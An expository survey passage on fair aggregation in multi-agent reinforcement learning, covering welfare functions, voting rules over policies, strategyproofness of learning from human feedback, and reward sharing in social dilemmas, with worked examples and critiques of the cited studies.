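Sometimes a trained policy already exists and stakeholders ask for a fairer one. Siddique, Li and colleagues leave the policy's network unchanged and train a second, smaller network to estimate how each available action would affect final welfare. Its inputs are the state and the running totals. When choosing an action, the system multiplies each action's original probability by a factor that increases with its welfare score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the original policy chooses action A 80% of the time and B 20%, and B's scaled score is 2 higher than A's, the new probabilities are 35% and 65%.

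A setting called λ controls how strongly the welfare scores count, and an operator can change it without retraining. But the system rescales the scores to have the same spread at every decision, so a trivial difference in welfare can affect the policy as much as a large one.

The paper's stated objective also differs from the one its method optimises. Siddique and colleagues argue that fairness requires optimising the welfare of expected returns, but their theorem about running totals applies to the expected welfare of each episode's returns. They treat the two as equivalent. If a coin toss decides between returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10), a Gini function with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 5 for the welfare of expected returns and 3 for expected welfare. The method may still be useful, but it aims for balance within episodes.

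The first experiment simulated the conservation of sea otters and the northern abalone, which otters eat. Standard training increased the population of the dominant species and did little for the other. The adjusted policies produced more balanced populations than any other method, including training on a Gini objective from the start, and their total was competitive with the other methods.

A task with four crops gave a less favourable result. The table compares three versions of PPO, a common training algorithm:

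| Version | Total reward | Reward from the worst-off crop | Reward from the best-off crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Adjusted after training | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Trained on the Gini objective | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The adjustment raised the total by 15% and reduced the measured inequality, but the worst-off crop still received almost nothing, so there was almost no improvement under a maximin criterion. Because standard training was supposed to maximise the total, the increase also suggests that the original policy was far from optimal even by that measure.

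Training on the Gini objective helped the worst-off crop with PPO but not with the other two algorithms in the study, where that crop's reward stayed at or below 0.05. Each method had only five runs. The adjustment's weak effect may arise because the second network learns mainly from what the original policy does. If that policy hardly ever harvests a crop, the network has little data from which to learn how to start harvesting it.

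### Preparing several policies when α is uncertain

Stakeholders may never agree on a value of α. Kim, Moondra and colleagues suggest training a small portfolio of policies and letting people compare their results. Their method covers the whole α-fair family, from the utilitarian sum (p = 1) to maximin (p → −∞), where p = 1 − α. They score each policy by the equal return from the earlier table.

A portfolio with a guarantee of 0.9 contains, for every p in this range, a policy that scores at least 90% of the best possible score. In the example with P, Q and R, Q alone has a guarantee of 0.75. Its score is lowest relative to the best under the maximin rule, where Q scores 3 and R scores 4. Adding R raises the guarantee to 0.81, and the lowest relative score is then under the utilitarian sum, where Q scores 5.67 and P scores 7. Adding P instead would leave the guarantee at 0.75.

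The main algorithm starts with p near the maximin end and finds the best policy there. It then searches for the highest p at which that policy still meets the guarantee, trains a new policy at that p, and repeats until it reaches the utilitarian sum. It can check a whole interval of p values from the two ends alone, because the score for a given set of returns never falls as p rises. If the old policy's score at the lower end is at least 90% of the best score at the upper end, the policy meets the guarantee throughout the interval.

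For a guarantee c, Kim, Moondra and colleagues proved that the number of policies grows at most in proportion to:

ln κ / ln(1/c)

Here κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. The bound does not depend on the number of stakeholders, but it grows as the guarantee gets stricter. Raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 makes it about 6.6 times as large. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy for each p.

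The researchers tested the method on aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a natural disaster, on health workers' calls to participants in an Indian maternal health programme, and on a simulated taxi with four routes. In each case they chose from a fixed collection of trained policies and estimated the guarantee by checking many values of p.

| Policies in the portfolio | Disaster aid | Health calls | Taxi |
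|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.97 |

Five policies were enough to reach 1.000 for disaster aid, and seven for health calls. Choosing five values of p at random gave only 0.889 and 0.957. The taxi results were more erratic. A portfolio of eight policies achieved 0.87 against a target of 0.9, probably because training did not always find the best policy.

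The main algorithm solves many optimisation problems to find a few useful policies. For disaster aid, it solved 62 to select five. Another method needs less computation because it solves only one problem per policy. It first optimises a welfare function near maximin, then the utilitarian sum, and then repeatedly the midpoint of the interval where the existing policies seem weakest. This method reached 0.921 with five policies for disaster aid and 0.990 with seven for health calls.

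This approach lets stakeholders discuss outcomes, which are easier to judge than a value of p. In the health programme, a portfolio of three policies showed how each would affect women of different ages and levels of education. For designers who prefer the Gini function, Siddique, Li and Cao train one network that takes the weights as an input, so users can obtain different policies without separate training.

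However, the guarantee applies to the welfare score, not to each stakeholder's return. In the example, a portfolio of only Q and R has a guarantee of 0.81, but stakeholder 2 would get 10 under P and at most 6 under Q or R. Before discarding a policy as nearly redundant, the designer should compare each stakeholder's returns as well as the welfare scores.

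## Voting over policies when rewards cannot be compared

If the stakeholders accept no common scale for their returns, the designer can ask each of them to rank the candidate policies and then apply a voting rule. Multiplying stakeholder 3's returns by 10, which changed the policy with the largest sum, leaves every ranking the same:

| Policy | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 | Borda score |
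|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1st | 1st | 3rd | 4 |
| Q | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 3 |
| R | 3rd | 3rd | 1st | 2 |

The Borda score here gives a policy one point for every policy ranked below it on each ballot. P wins, although stakeholder 3 likes it least. Ballots rank policies without measuring how much better one is than another, so we can't tell from them how bad this outcome is for stakeholder 3.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

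Suppose residents, developers and planners have these rankings for a vacant site:

- Residents: park, housing, offices
- Developers: housing, offices, park
- Planners: offices, park, housing

Two of the three groups prefer the park to housing, two prefer housing to offices, and two prefer offices to the park, so every option loses to another by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. The order of voting then decides the result. If the park first faces housing and the winner faces offices, the site becomes offices. If housing first faces offices and the winner faces the park, the site becomes a park.

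Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a method that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
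- No single person's strict preferences always prevail.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second and the Borda count fails the last. For example, if stakeholder 3 in the table above moves Q from second place to first, above R, Q's score rises to 4 and ties with P's, even though no stakeholder has changed how they rank P against Q.

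A designer can avoid Arrow's theorem by dropping one of its conditions. If stakeholders are voting only on how much of a site should be green, and each likes a share less the further it is from their favourite, the median favourite cannot lose a majority vote. Most plans involve several such questions at once, and majority preferences can then cycle again. Arrow also assumed that strengths of preference cannot be compared between people. A designer who rejects that assumption can go back to a welfare function.

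A learned reward can violate even a condition as weak as unanimity. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons can rank an option below one that everyone considers worse. This can happen with only three voters and two features, even if the reward function can be a polynomial of any fixed degree. The Borda count respects unanimity, so the violation comes from restricting the shape of the reward function. Voting directly over policies avoids this problem.

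### Why stakeholders may misreport

Under the Borda count, a voter can gain by casting a false ballot, as the earlier vote over colours showed. Here, stakeholder 3 could put Q first even though it prefers R. P and Q would then tie, and if a coin toss broke the tie, stakeholder 3's expected return would rise from 1 to 2.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved that if a voting rule doesn't use chance and at least three options can win, then either one voter always gets their way or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard derived this from a broader theorem that covers any procedure without chance, whatever form the reports take. Asking stakeholders for full reward functions instead of rankings therefore doesn't remove the incentive to lie.

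Adding chance to the vote helps a little. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) showed that an honest scheme must be a random mixture of rules, each of which either can be influenced by only one person or can select only one of two fixed options. For example, a scheme could draw a stakeholder at random and adopt their favourite policy. Nobody gains by lying, because a ballot matters only when its owner is drawn. With P, Q and R, this lottery gives expected returns of 8, 8 and 2.

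Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extended these results to learned policies. They studied k people who label pairs of behaviours, and measured success by the average of their returns. Under existing methods, including one that maximises the smallest return, labellers can gain by misreporting their preferences. Under a method that maximises the average return, a single dishonest labeller can reduce that average to almost nothing in the worst case. The labeller does this by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, which draws the policy towards it.

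Making honesty the best strategy for labellers can also reduce the average return. Kleine Buening and colleagues translated the learning problem into an election and proved that any method with this property can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average return, where k is the number of labellers.

Their compromise fits a separate reward function to each labeller and takes the median weight on each feature, allowing cautiously for estimation error. Suppose three people give green space weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the third person claims a weight of 5, the mean rises from 0.53 to 1.9, but the median stays at 0.5. With enough data, labellers gain almost nothing by lying, and the method approaches the best average as both labellers and data increase.

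The proof requires that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. Land use doesn't meet this condition, because a parcel that becomes a park cannot also hold offices. An average return also assumes a common scale, so the method doesn't help stakeholders who reject such a scale.

### Ranking every possible policy

A vote over three policies does not settle who should choose the three. Letting stakeholders rank every possible policy would avoid that question, but even a modest problem with 243 states and six actions has about 10^189 deterministic policies, too many to list. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) presents a way to rank all possible policies without listing them.

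They describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. These frequencies contain everything needed to calculate a stakeholder's return:

return = sum over state–action pairs of (frequency × reward)

The frequencies of an achievable policy are never negative and add up to 1, and the policy enters each state as often as it leaves it. Discounting changes the last condition slightly. The points that meet these conditions form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each point corresponds to a policy, which may choose actions at random.

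A policy's rank for a stakeholder is the share of the polytope's volume that gives the stakeholder a lower return. A stakeholder prefers a policy with a rank of 0.8 to 80% of all policies. Multiplying the stakeholder's rewards by 10 or adding a constant to them does not change the ranks.

The method produces one joint policy from the reward functions of stakeholders, who have no agents of their own. A designer can apply it to several agents by treating each combination of their actions as a single action, but five agents with six actions each have 7,776 combinations. Alamdari and colleagues say that scaling beyond thousands of stakeholders, states and actions would require better algorithms.

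### Four rules for choosing a policy

Once policies have ranks, familiar voting rules apply. The Borda count chooses the policy with the highest sum of stakeholders' ranks. Under α-approval, a stakeholder approves a policy if its rank is at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. Setting α to 1 gives plurality voting, in which stakeholders approve only their best policies.

Under the proportional veto core, each group of stakeholders can block a share of policies equal to its share of the population. For example, 60% of the stakeholders can block a proposed policy if they all prefer slightly more than 40% of the policies to it. To find a policy that no group can block, an algorithm lets each of n stakeholders in turn remove their least preferred part of the polytope, just under 1/n of the original volume, and then chooses a policy from what is left.

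A policy is q-quantile fair if every stakeholder, including the one who ranks it lowest, prefers it to at least a fraction q of all policies. The max-quantile rule chooses a policy with the largest possible q.

A small example shows how far these rules can differ. A district must divide its vacant parcels between green space and offices. One resident wants as much green space as possible, and two developers want as many offices as possible. If a policy turns a share g of the parcels into green space, its rank is g for the resident and 1 − g for each developer.

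| Rule | Green share | Resident's rank | Each developer's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% approval | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional veto core | about 33% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Max-quantile | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Borda total is g + 2(1 − g) = 2 − g, which is highest at g = 0, so the majority gets all the land. Under 90% approval, both developers approve any green share up to 10%, and the tie-break described below then selects zero. The veto core divides the land in proportion to group size. Max-quantile does not depend on group size and would give the same answer with 50 developers. A designer who turns to voting to avoid choosing a welfare function therefore still has to decide how much group size should count.

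### What the 37% guarantee means

Alamdari and colleagues proved that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for every stakeholder at once, however many there are and however much they disagree. The proof uses Branko Grünbaum's 1960 inequality, by which any flat cut through the centre of mass of a polytope leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Each stakeholder's preferences define such a cut, so the policy at the centre of mass meets the guarantee.

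No general guarantee can be higher. Suppose there are three land uses, and each of three stakeholders dislikes a different one and is indifferent between the other two. Every plan devotes at least a third of the land to some use, and for the stakeholder who dislikes that use, the plan's rank is at most (2/3)² = 0.44. With ten uses and ten stakeholders, the limit is 0.39, and it approaches 1/e as the number grows. (The published version has each stakeholder liking one action instead of disliking it. That looks like a slip, since the centre would then have a rank of 0.56 for everyone with three actions.)

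The policy at the centre meets the guarantee without taking into account what the stakeholders want. The max-quantile algorithm looks for a policy that does better than the guarantee. It tries a value of q, calculates the return each stakeholder needs to reach that rank, and checks whether any single policy provides all those returns. If one does, the algorithm tries a higher q. Otherwise, it tries a lower one.

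Many policies may reach the highest q. Alamdari and colleagues choose the one among them with the largest sum of returns, which ensures that no other policy Pareto-dominates it. After normalisation by range, this tie-break does not depend on the original units. But it still adds up different people's returns, so it makes the comparison that voting was supposed to avoid, though only to break ties.

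A plan can also rank high for a stakeholder but give them a low return. With ten land uses, most points in the polytope are mixtures that give each use a small share. If a stakeholder cares about only one use, they will prefer a plan that gives that use 30% of the land over 96% of all plans, although their return is 30% of the maximum. Designers who report ranks should also report normalised returns.

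### Which rules are hard to compute

Max-quantile and the veto core are manageable to compute, except for the volumes, which usually have to be estimated. Plurality is much harder. Alamdari and colleagues proved that finding the policy with the most plurality votes is NP-hard, so computer scientists know of no fast method that always works, and most doubt that one exists. Even getting reasonably close to the best vote count is NP-hard.

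Their proof represents stakeholders as points in a network and connects any two who have a dispute. Each dispute becomes a state in which the policy must side with one of the two. A stakeholder approves only a policy that takes their side every time, so two stakeholders with a dispute never approve the same policy. Finding the most popular policy therefore means finding the largest group of stakeholders with no disputes among them, which is a well-known hard problem.

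Approval voting is also NP-hard when α is above 7/8. It is easy when α is 1/e or below, because the policy at the centre has everyone's approval. The paper does not settle how hard the Borda count is to compute, but it shows that a policy with a quantile fairness of q achieves at least a share q of the highest possible Borda total. In practice, the researchers computed approval winners and approximate Borda winners with standard optimisation software. The approval computation needs only one yes-or-no variable per stakeholder.

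### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspection service with five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, risky or in an incident, which gives 243 states. At each step the inspector visits at most one warehouse, and the visit returns it to normal. An unvisited warehouse gets one stage worse with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8.

Each stakeholder loses 1 for each inspection and much more for an incident at a warehouse they value. The researchers multiplied each stakeholder's incident penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of stakeholders. With five stakeholders, one person's penalties could therefore be 20 times as large as another's for the same incident.

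In one version, five stakeholders each valued a different warehouse. In another, ten stakeholders valued random sets of warehouses. The table gives the Gini index of inequality and Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the stakeholders' returns. Both measures use returns normalised by range and are averaged over ten simulated environments.

| Rule | Gini, 5 stakeholders | Nash welfare, 5 stakeholders | Gini, 10 stakeholders | Nash welfare, 10 stakeholders |
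|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Maximin | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 80% approval | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

With five stakeholders, the sum did very little for one of them, while Borda and max-quantile gave all five nearly equal outcomes. With ten, max-quantile gave the most equal outcomes but had slightly lower Nash welfare than the other voting rules. Plurality gave one stakeholder a perfect outcome and did little for nearly all the others.

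The comparison disadvantages the sum and maximin because both rules used returns that included the random factors, while the measures of success removed them. The experiment confirms that arbitrary units can ruin a welfare function, but it doesn't show that voting is better than adding normalised returns or using the Nash rule, because it tested neither. If the factors reflected real differences in harm, so that an incident hurt one person 20 times as much, neglecting the others might be justified.

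### Strength of preference

In the example with green space and offices, the Borda count gives the resident nothing, whether the resident loses a pleasant view or a home. The most common objection to voting is that it ignores this difference in strength of preference, but the objection applies only partly to ranks based on volume. The polytope includes random and mixed policies, so a stakeholder's ranking of them reflects how much they prefer a park to housing relative to how much they prefer housing to offices. The ranks still don't compare one stakeholder's strength of preference with another's.

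Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this kind of omission can cost when people only compare pairs of options. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method actually achieves, in the worst case. People's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β measures how reliably they choose the option they prefer. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

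(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

When β is 5, someone who values one option at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time. The formula then gives 2.53, so even the best method may achieve only about 39% of the attainable average. For large β, the Borda count's worst case is at least about twice as bad as the best method's.

A rule called maximal lotteries reaches the limit. It selects a random mixture of options that no other option beats by majority on average. In the cycle with the park, housing and offices, it gives each a probability of one third. Gölz and colleagues found that a version of this rule for training language models keeps its guarantee when the new policy must stay close to an existing one. Under the same restriction, the worst case for standard reinforcement learning from human feedback grows exponentially with β or is unbounded.

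Distortion relies on averaging different people's utilities, so a designer who thinks such averages are meaningless will not be concerned about it. A designer who is concerned about it needs evidence about the size of each loss, though the evidence may not have to cover every loss. For example, if all parties agree that nobody should lose a home, the designer can remove the policies that would cause this and rank the rest.

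### Duplicated actions

Volumes depend on how the designer lists the actions. In a simpler version of the example, one resident wants green space, one developer wants offices, and max-quantile makes half the land green. Now suppose the designer lists brick-fronted and glass-fronted offices as separate actions, although neither stakeholder cares about the difference. The polytope changes from a line to a triangle, and plans with many offices fill a larger part of it. For a green share g, the developer's rank becomes (1 − g)² and the resident's becomes 1 − (1 − g)². These are equal when g is 29%, so max-quantile now makes 29% of the land green. With ten kinds of office, the green share falls to 7%.

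The resident now seems easy to please because so many of the possible plans are worse, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A developer who helps write the list of actions could gain a lot by adding trivial variations.

Ordinary elections have the same problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a group choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant when somebody adds a second Chinese restaurant. A rule is independent of clones if such an addition never makes a difference. The Borda count is not independent of clones, because if two near-copies of Q join P, Q and R, and everyone ranks them just below Q, then Q beats P by 9 points to 8.

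Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, reduce the influence of near-copies on rewards learned from comparisons by giving less weight to options that closely resemble others and more to distinctive ones. They proved that adding a near-copy then has little effect on the learned reward. In a test where language models judged answers to a single prompt, near-copies changed the standard method's rewards considerably more than the new method's. However, someone has to define resemblance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that near-copies are harder to handle than exact copies, which are often easy to merge.

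For policy aggregation, a designer could measure volume in the set of achievable returns instead of the set of frequencies. A plan with brick offices and a plan with glass offices give both stakeholders the same returns, so they become a single point in this set, and the green share goes back to 50%. Multiplying one stakeholder's rewards by 10 scales all volumes equally, so the ranks don't change. Grünbaum's inequality still applies.

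The drawback is that a policy's rank for one stakeholder then depends on who the others are. Suppose the land can become green space, housing or offices. If a resident who wants green space is the only stakeholder, a plan that is half green has a rank of 0.5. If someone who wants housing joins, the plan's rank for the resident rises to 0.75. The designer would therefore have to settle the list of stakeholders before calculating any ranks.

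Stakeholders could also misreport their rewards. Alamdari and colleagues expect a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to hold for their rules, but argue that lying would be difficult if the rewards were inferred from observed behaviour, since a stakeholder would have to act against their own interests to mislead the system. This protection is weaker against stakeholders who can stage behaviour with little harm to their own interests, such as a developer who files planning applications for buildings it never intends to construct.

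### Agents that learn how to vote

Instead of trying to prevent strategic voting, Adams, Majumdar and Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting*, trained agents to do it. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. The researchers modelled two real elections and gave each voter a separate agent with its own network:

| | Aarau, Switzerland, 2023 | Toulouse, France, 2019 |
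|---|---|---|
| Voters | 1,703 | 1,494 |
| Projects | 33 | 30 |
| Budget | 50,000 francs | 1,000,000 euros |
| Tokens per voter | 10 | 7 |
| Original voting rule | Equal shares | Greedy |

Every voter gets the same number of tokens and can spread them over the projects as they like, which lets voters express some strength of preference. The greedy rule repeatedly funds the most popular project that the remaining budget can cover. The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters and spends each voter's share on projects they supported, with a further rule for any money left over.

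An agent earns this reward:

reward = sum over winning projects of [log(cost) × (shared areas / voter's areas) × (shared areas / project's areas) × (tokens given / total tokens)]

The areas are nine public concerns, such as culture, welfare and environmental protection. Suppose a voter cares about culture and the environment and gives 3 of 10 tokens to a project that costs 10,000 francs and serves the environment and public transport. The agent earns 9.21 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.69 if the project wins and nothing from it if it loses. Adams and colleagues left out any bonus for the common good so that nobody could object that a compromise was against the voter's own interest.

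There are about 1.5 billion ways to distribute ten tokens over Aarau's 33 projects. The network therefore has ten branches, each placing one token, so it needs only 330 outputs. The agents trained for 400 simulated elections, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

They measured satisfaction as the share of winning projects to which a voter had given tokens. The first figure in each cell comes from the real ballots and the second from the trained agents:

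| Election and rule | Gini index | Lowest satisfaction | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarau, equal shares | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0% → 5.3% | 16.9% → 31.1% |
| Aarau, greedy | 0.33 → 0.17 | 0% → 0% | 27.8% → 36.7% |
| Toulouse, equal shares | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0% → 8.7% | 9.9% → 23.6% |
| Toulouse, greedy | 0.34 → 0.12 | 0% → 5.3% | 14.6% → 25.0% |

Satisfaction rose and became more equal in all four cases. The voting rule still mattered after training, since equal shares gave less inequality but lower average satisfaction than greedy in both cities. The agents reached these results mainly by moving tokens from expensive projects to cheaper ones, which Adams and colleagues interpret as a route to fair compromise.

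The reward probably encourages that shift because it uses the logarithm of cost. An agent that moves all its tokens from a 50,000-franc project to an equally suitable 5,000-franc one loses only 21% of its reward, assuming either project would win. The cheaper project is easier to fit into the budget, so the move is usually worthwhile. If the reward were proportional to cost, the loss would be 90%, and the agents might have compromised on something else.

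The gains in satisfaction are also less certain than they look. The data didn't record voters' concerns, so the researchers assumed that people favoured every area served by any project they had voted for, an assumption they call crude. They then scored each agent's satisfaction against its own new ballot, so an agent that learns to give tokens to likely winners raises its score even if the same projects win. In Toulouse under equal shares, the average amount spent per voter on projects they supported fell from 667 to 502 euros, which implies that about a quarter of the budget went unspent or paid for projects no agent had voted for. Scoring both sets of winning projects against the original ballots would show whether the compromise gave people more of what they had asked for.

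## How much each agent should care about the others

Welfare functions and votes select one joint policy for everybody. A designer can also let each stakeholder's agent learn for itself, and decide how much its reward depends on the results of the others. The simplest formula adds a share of the other agents' rewards to its own:

training reward of agent i = rᵢ + α × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

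Here rᵢ is the agent's role-specific reward, and α is the weight it places on the other agents' rewards. This α is unrelated to the one in α-fairness. Each agent has an individual reward when α is 0, and all agents train on the same sum, a team reward, when α is 1. Values in between give a mixed reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis used a similar formula to infer how altruistic people are, but here the designer chooses α.

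A designer can also limit reward sharing to members of the same group. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023), agents split rewards equally within their own team, as if several developers pooled their profits but ignored the residents.

### A social dilemma with four payoffs

In a social dilemma, each agent does better by acting selfishly, but all of them would be better off if everyone cooperated. Suppose two landowners share a stream that floods. Each can leave a strip of land unbuilt (cooperate) or build on it (defect). The first number in each cell is the row owner's payoff:

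| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Researchers label these payoffs T = 4 (the temptation to defect), R = 3 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 2 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = 1 (the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting raises an owner's payoff by 1 and lowers the neighbour's by 2, whatever the neighbour does, so two selfish agents both defect and get 2 each.

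If each agent adds α times the other's payoff to its own, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 + 3α, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 4 + α. Mutual cooperation therefore becomes an equilibrium at α = 0.5. Above 0.5, cooperating is also better against a defector, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, express this threshold as the share of its own reward that an agent can keep. With two agents, an α of 0.5 means keeping two thirds and handing over one third. They count a dilemma as resolved only if cooperation is each agent's best choice whatever the others do, which is stricter than requiring mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium.

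Scaling both owners' payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold, but scaling only one owner's does. If the first owner's payoffs are ten times as large, defecting raises that owner's payoff by 10 and still lowers the neighbour's by 2, so the first agent needs an α of 5 to cooperate, while the neighbour's agent needs only 0.05. A single α for everyone therefore makes sense only after the designer has put the rewards on a common scale.

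It also matters which agents each agent cares about. In one of Willis and colleagues' three-agent games, an agent gains 1 by defecting, while cooperating gives 3 to one neighbour. If agents divide what they hand over equally among the others, each can keep at most 60% of its reward before defection becomes more rewarding than cooperation. If each gives only to the agent whose choice affects it, it can keep 75%. By the same calculation, ten agents in a ring could each keep 25% with equal division and still 75% with targeted sharing. So in a land-use model, a developer's reward should give more weight to residents downstream of the building site than to residents across town.

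### What logarithms change

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu and colleagues use the logarithms of the payoffs, in keeping with the Nash rule. Each agent's utility is ln(own payoff) + α × ln(other's payoff). Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if:

(1 + α) ln 3 ≥ ln 4 + α ln 1

Since ln 1 is 0, this requires α ≥ ln(4/3) / ln 3, or about 0.26. The general formula is (ln T − ln R) / (ln R − ln S). The threshold is below 0.5 because a logarithm gives more weight to the neighbour's fall from 3 to 1 than to the defector's rise from 3 to 4.

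However, mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Each agent gets (1 + α) ln 2 when both defect, while an agent that cooperates alone gets ln 1 + α ln 4 = 2α ln 2. Cooperating alone is therefore worse for every α below 1 and equally good when α is 1.

| α | Equilibria with ordinary payoffs | Equilibria with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.26 | Mutual defection | Mutual defection |
| Between 0.26 and 0.5 | Mutual defection | Both |
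| Between 0.5 and 1 | Mutual cooperation | Both |

Cooperation can last above the threshold of 0.26, but agents may not learn to cooperate. With α at 0.5, cooperating is the better choice only if the neighbour cooperates at least 57% of the time. Two agents that start by choosing at random, with even odds, will tend to drift towards mutual defection.

Like the Nash product, this result depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff raises the threshold for cooperation to 0.44, and mutual defection stops being an equilibrium at 0.56.

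The equilibria also depend on whether the logarithm is taken before or after averaging. For longer games, Xu and colleagues take the logarithm of each agent's expected return instead of each payoff. In the landowners' game, an agent with an α of 0.3 would then score 1.428 by always cooperating with a cooperative neighbour, but 1.440 by defecting one time in ten. Once agents can randomise like this, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium only when α reaches 0.5, which is also where mutual defection stops being one. This removes both the advantage of the lower threshold and the second equilibrium.

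### Finding the threshold by training

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimate the threshold for Markov games by experiment, because it can't be read directly from a payoff table. They first train selfish agents, adding them to the game one at a time. They then repeatedly reduce the share of its own reward that each agent keeps, and continue training after each reduction. The threshold is the largest share at which the group's total return is not statistically worse than the best total they find.

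The experiments used seven agents and five random seeds in versions of Commons Harvest and Clean Up, the orchard and river games described earlier. In the table, α is the weight an agent gives to each of the other agents' rewards, relative to the weight on its own.

| Share kept | Equivalent α | Total return, Commons Harvest | Total return, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
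| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated threshold is an α between 0.33 and 0.40 for Commons Harvest and between 0.40 and 0.50 for Clean Up. In a separate test, agents trained at the threshold did better in both games than agents with a full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps more of its own reward can more easily learn which of its actions lead to reward.

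Agents that had first learned the game alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others, learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing than agents that started out selfish, though more slowly. The researchers still recommend the threshold found from a selfish start, because with less sharing some groups may stay in a selfish equilibrium.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, the poor collective result came from a failure to learn rather than from conflicting interests. Selfish agents would have gained from eating the mushrooms that benefit everyone, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, but they learned this only when the researchers introduced them gradually. Sharing rewards did not help, so raising α would not have solved the problem.

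After training with shared rewards in Clean Up, one agent cleaned the river full-time and harvested no apples. Willis and colleagues assume a binding agreement under which the others give it part of their harvest. If α only changes the rewards used in training, none of the harvest is transferred, and the stakeholder whose agent cleans the river gets nothing. This is another reason to record each stakeholder's return from the unmixed reward.

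### What a team reward hides

Training agents to serve the group may lower the group's total reward. *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, by Dong, Li and colleagues, compared methods on three tasks with scarce resources. Agents trained only on their own reward earned a higher total than agents trained with the same algorithm on the average reward. The likely cause is the credit assignment problem described in the first section.

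Suppose three agents each place a playground, and the team score is the number of households within walking distance of at least one. A's playground reaches 50 households. B's reaches 40, but A's already reaches 30 of them. C's reaches 20 that the other two don't. The team score is 50 + 10 + 20 = 80, and a team reward gives every agent 80.

A difference reward instead measures what an agent adds:

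difference reward = team score with the agent − team score without it

Without B the score would be 70, so B's difference reward is 10. Without C it would be 60, so C's is 20. Now suppose B moves to a site that serves 25 households nobody else reaches, while C moves to one that serves only households A already covers:

| | Team score | B's difference reward | C's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
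| Before | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| After both move | 75 | 25 | 0 |

B made a good move, but its team reward fell by 5, so a learning algorithm might undo the move. The difference reward gives B and C the right signals. It also keeps each agent's incentive in line with the team's, because the score it subtracts, the team's score without that agent, doesn't depend on what the agent does. If B alone had moved, its difference reward and the team score would both have risen by 15.

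To calculate the score without an agent, designers usually replace its action with a default, such as building nothing. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that a good default can be hard to choose, and that the designer needs either the full reward function or a simulator that can return to the same state and try the default action. One solution is to subtract the average score over the actions the agent's current policy might have taken. Another, called COMA, uses a neural network to estimate the scores.

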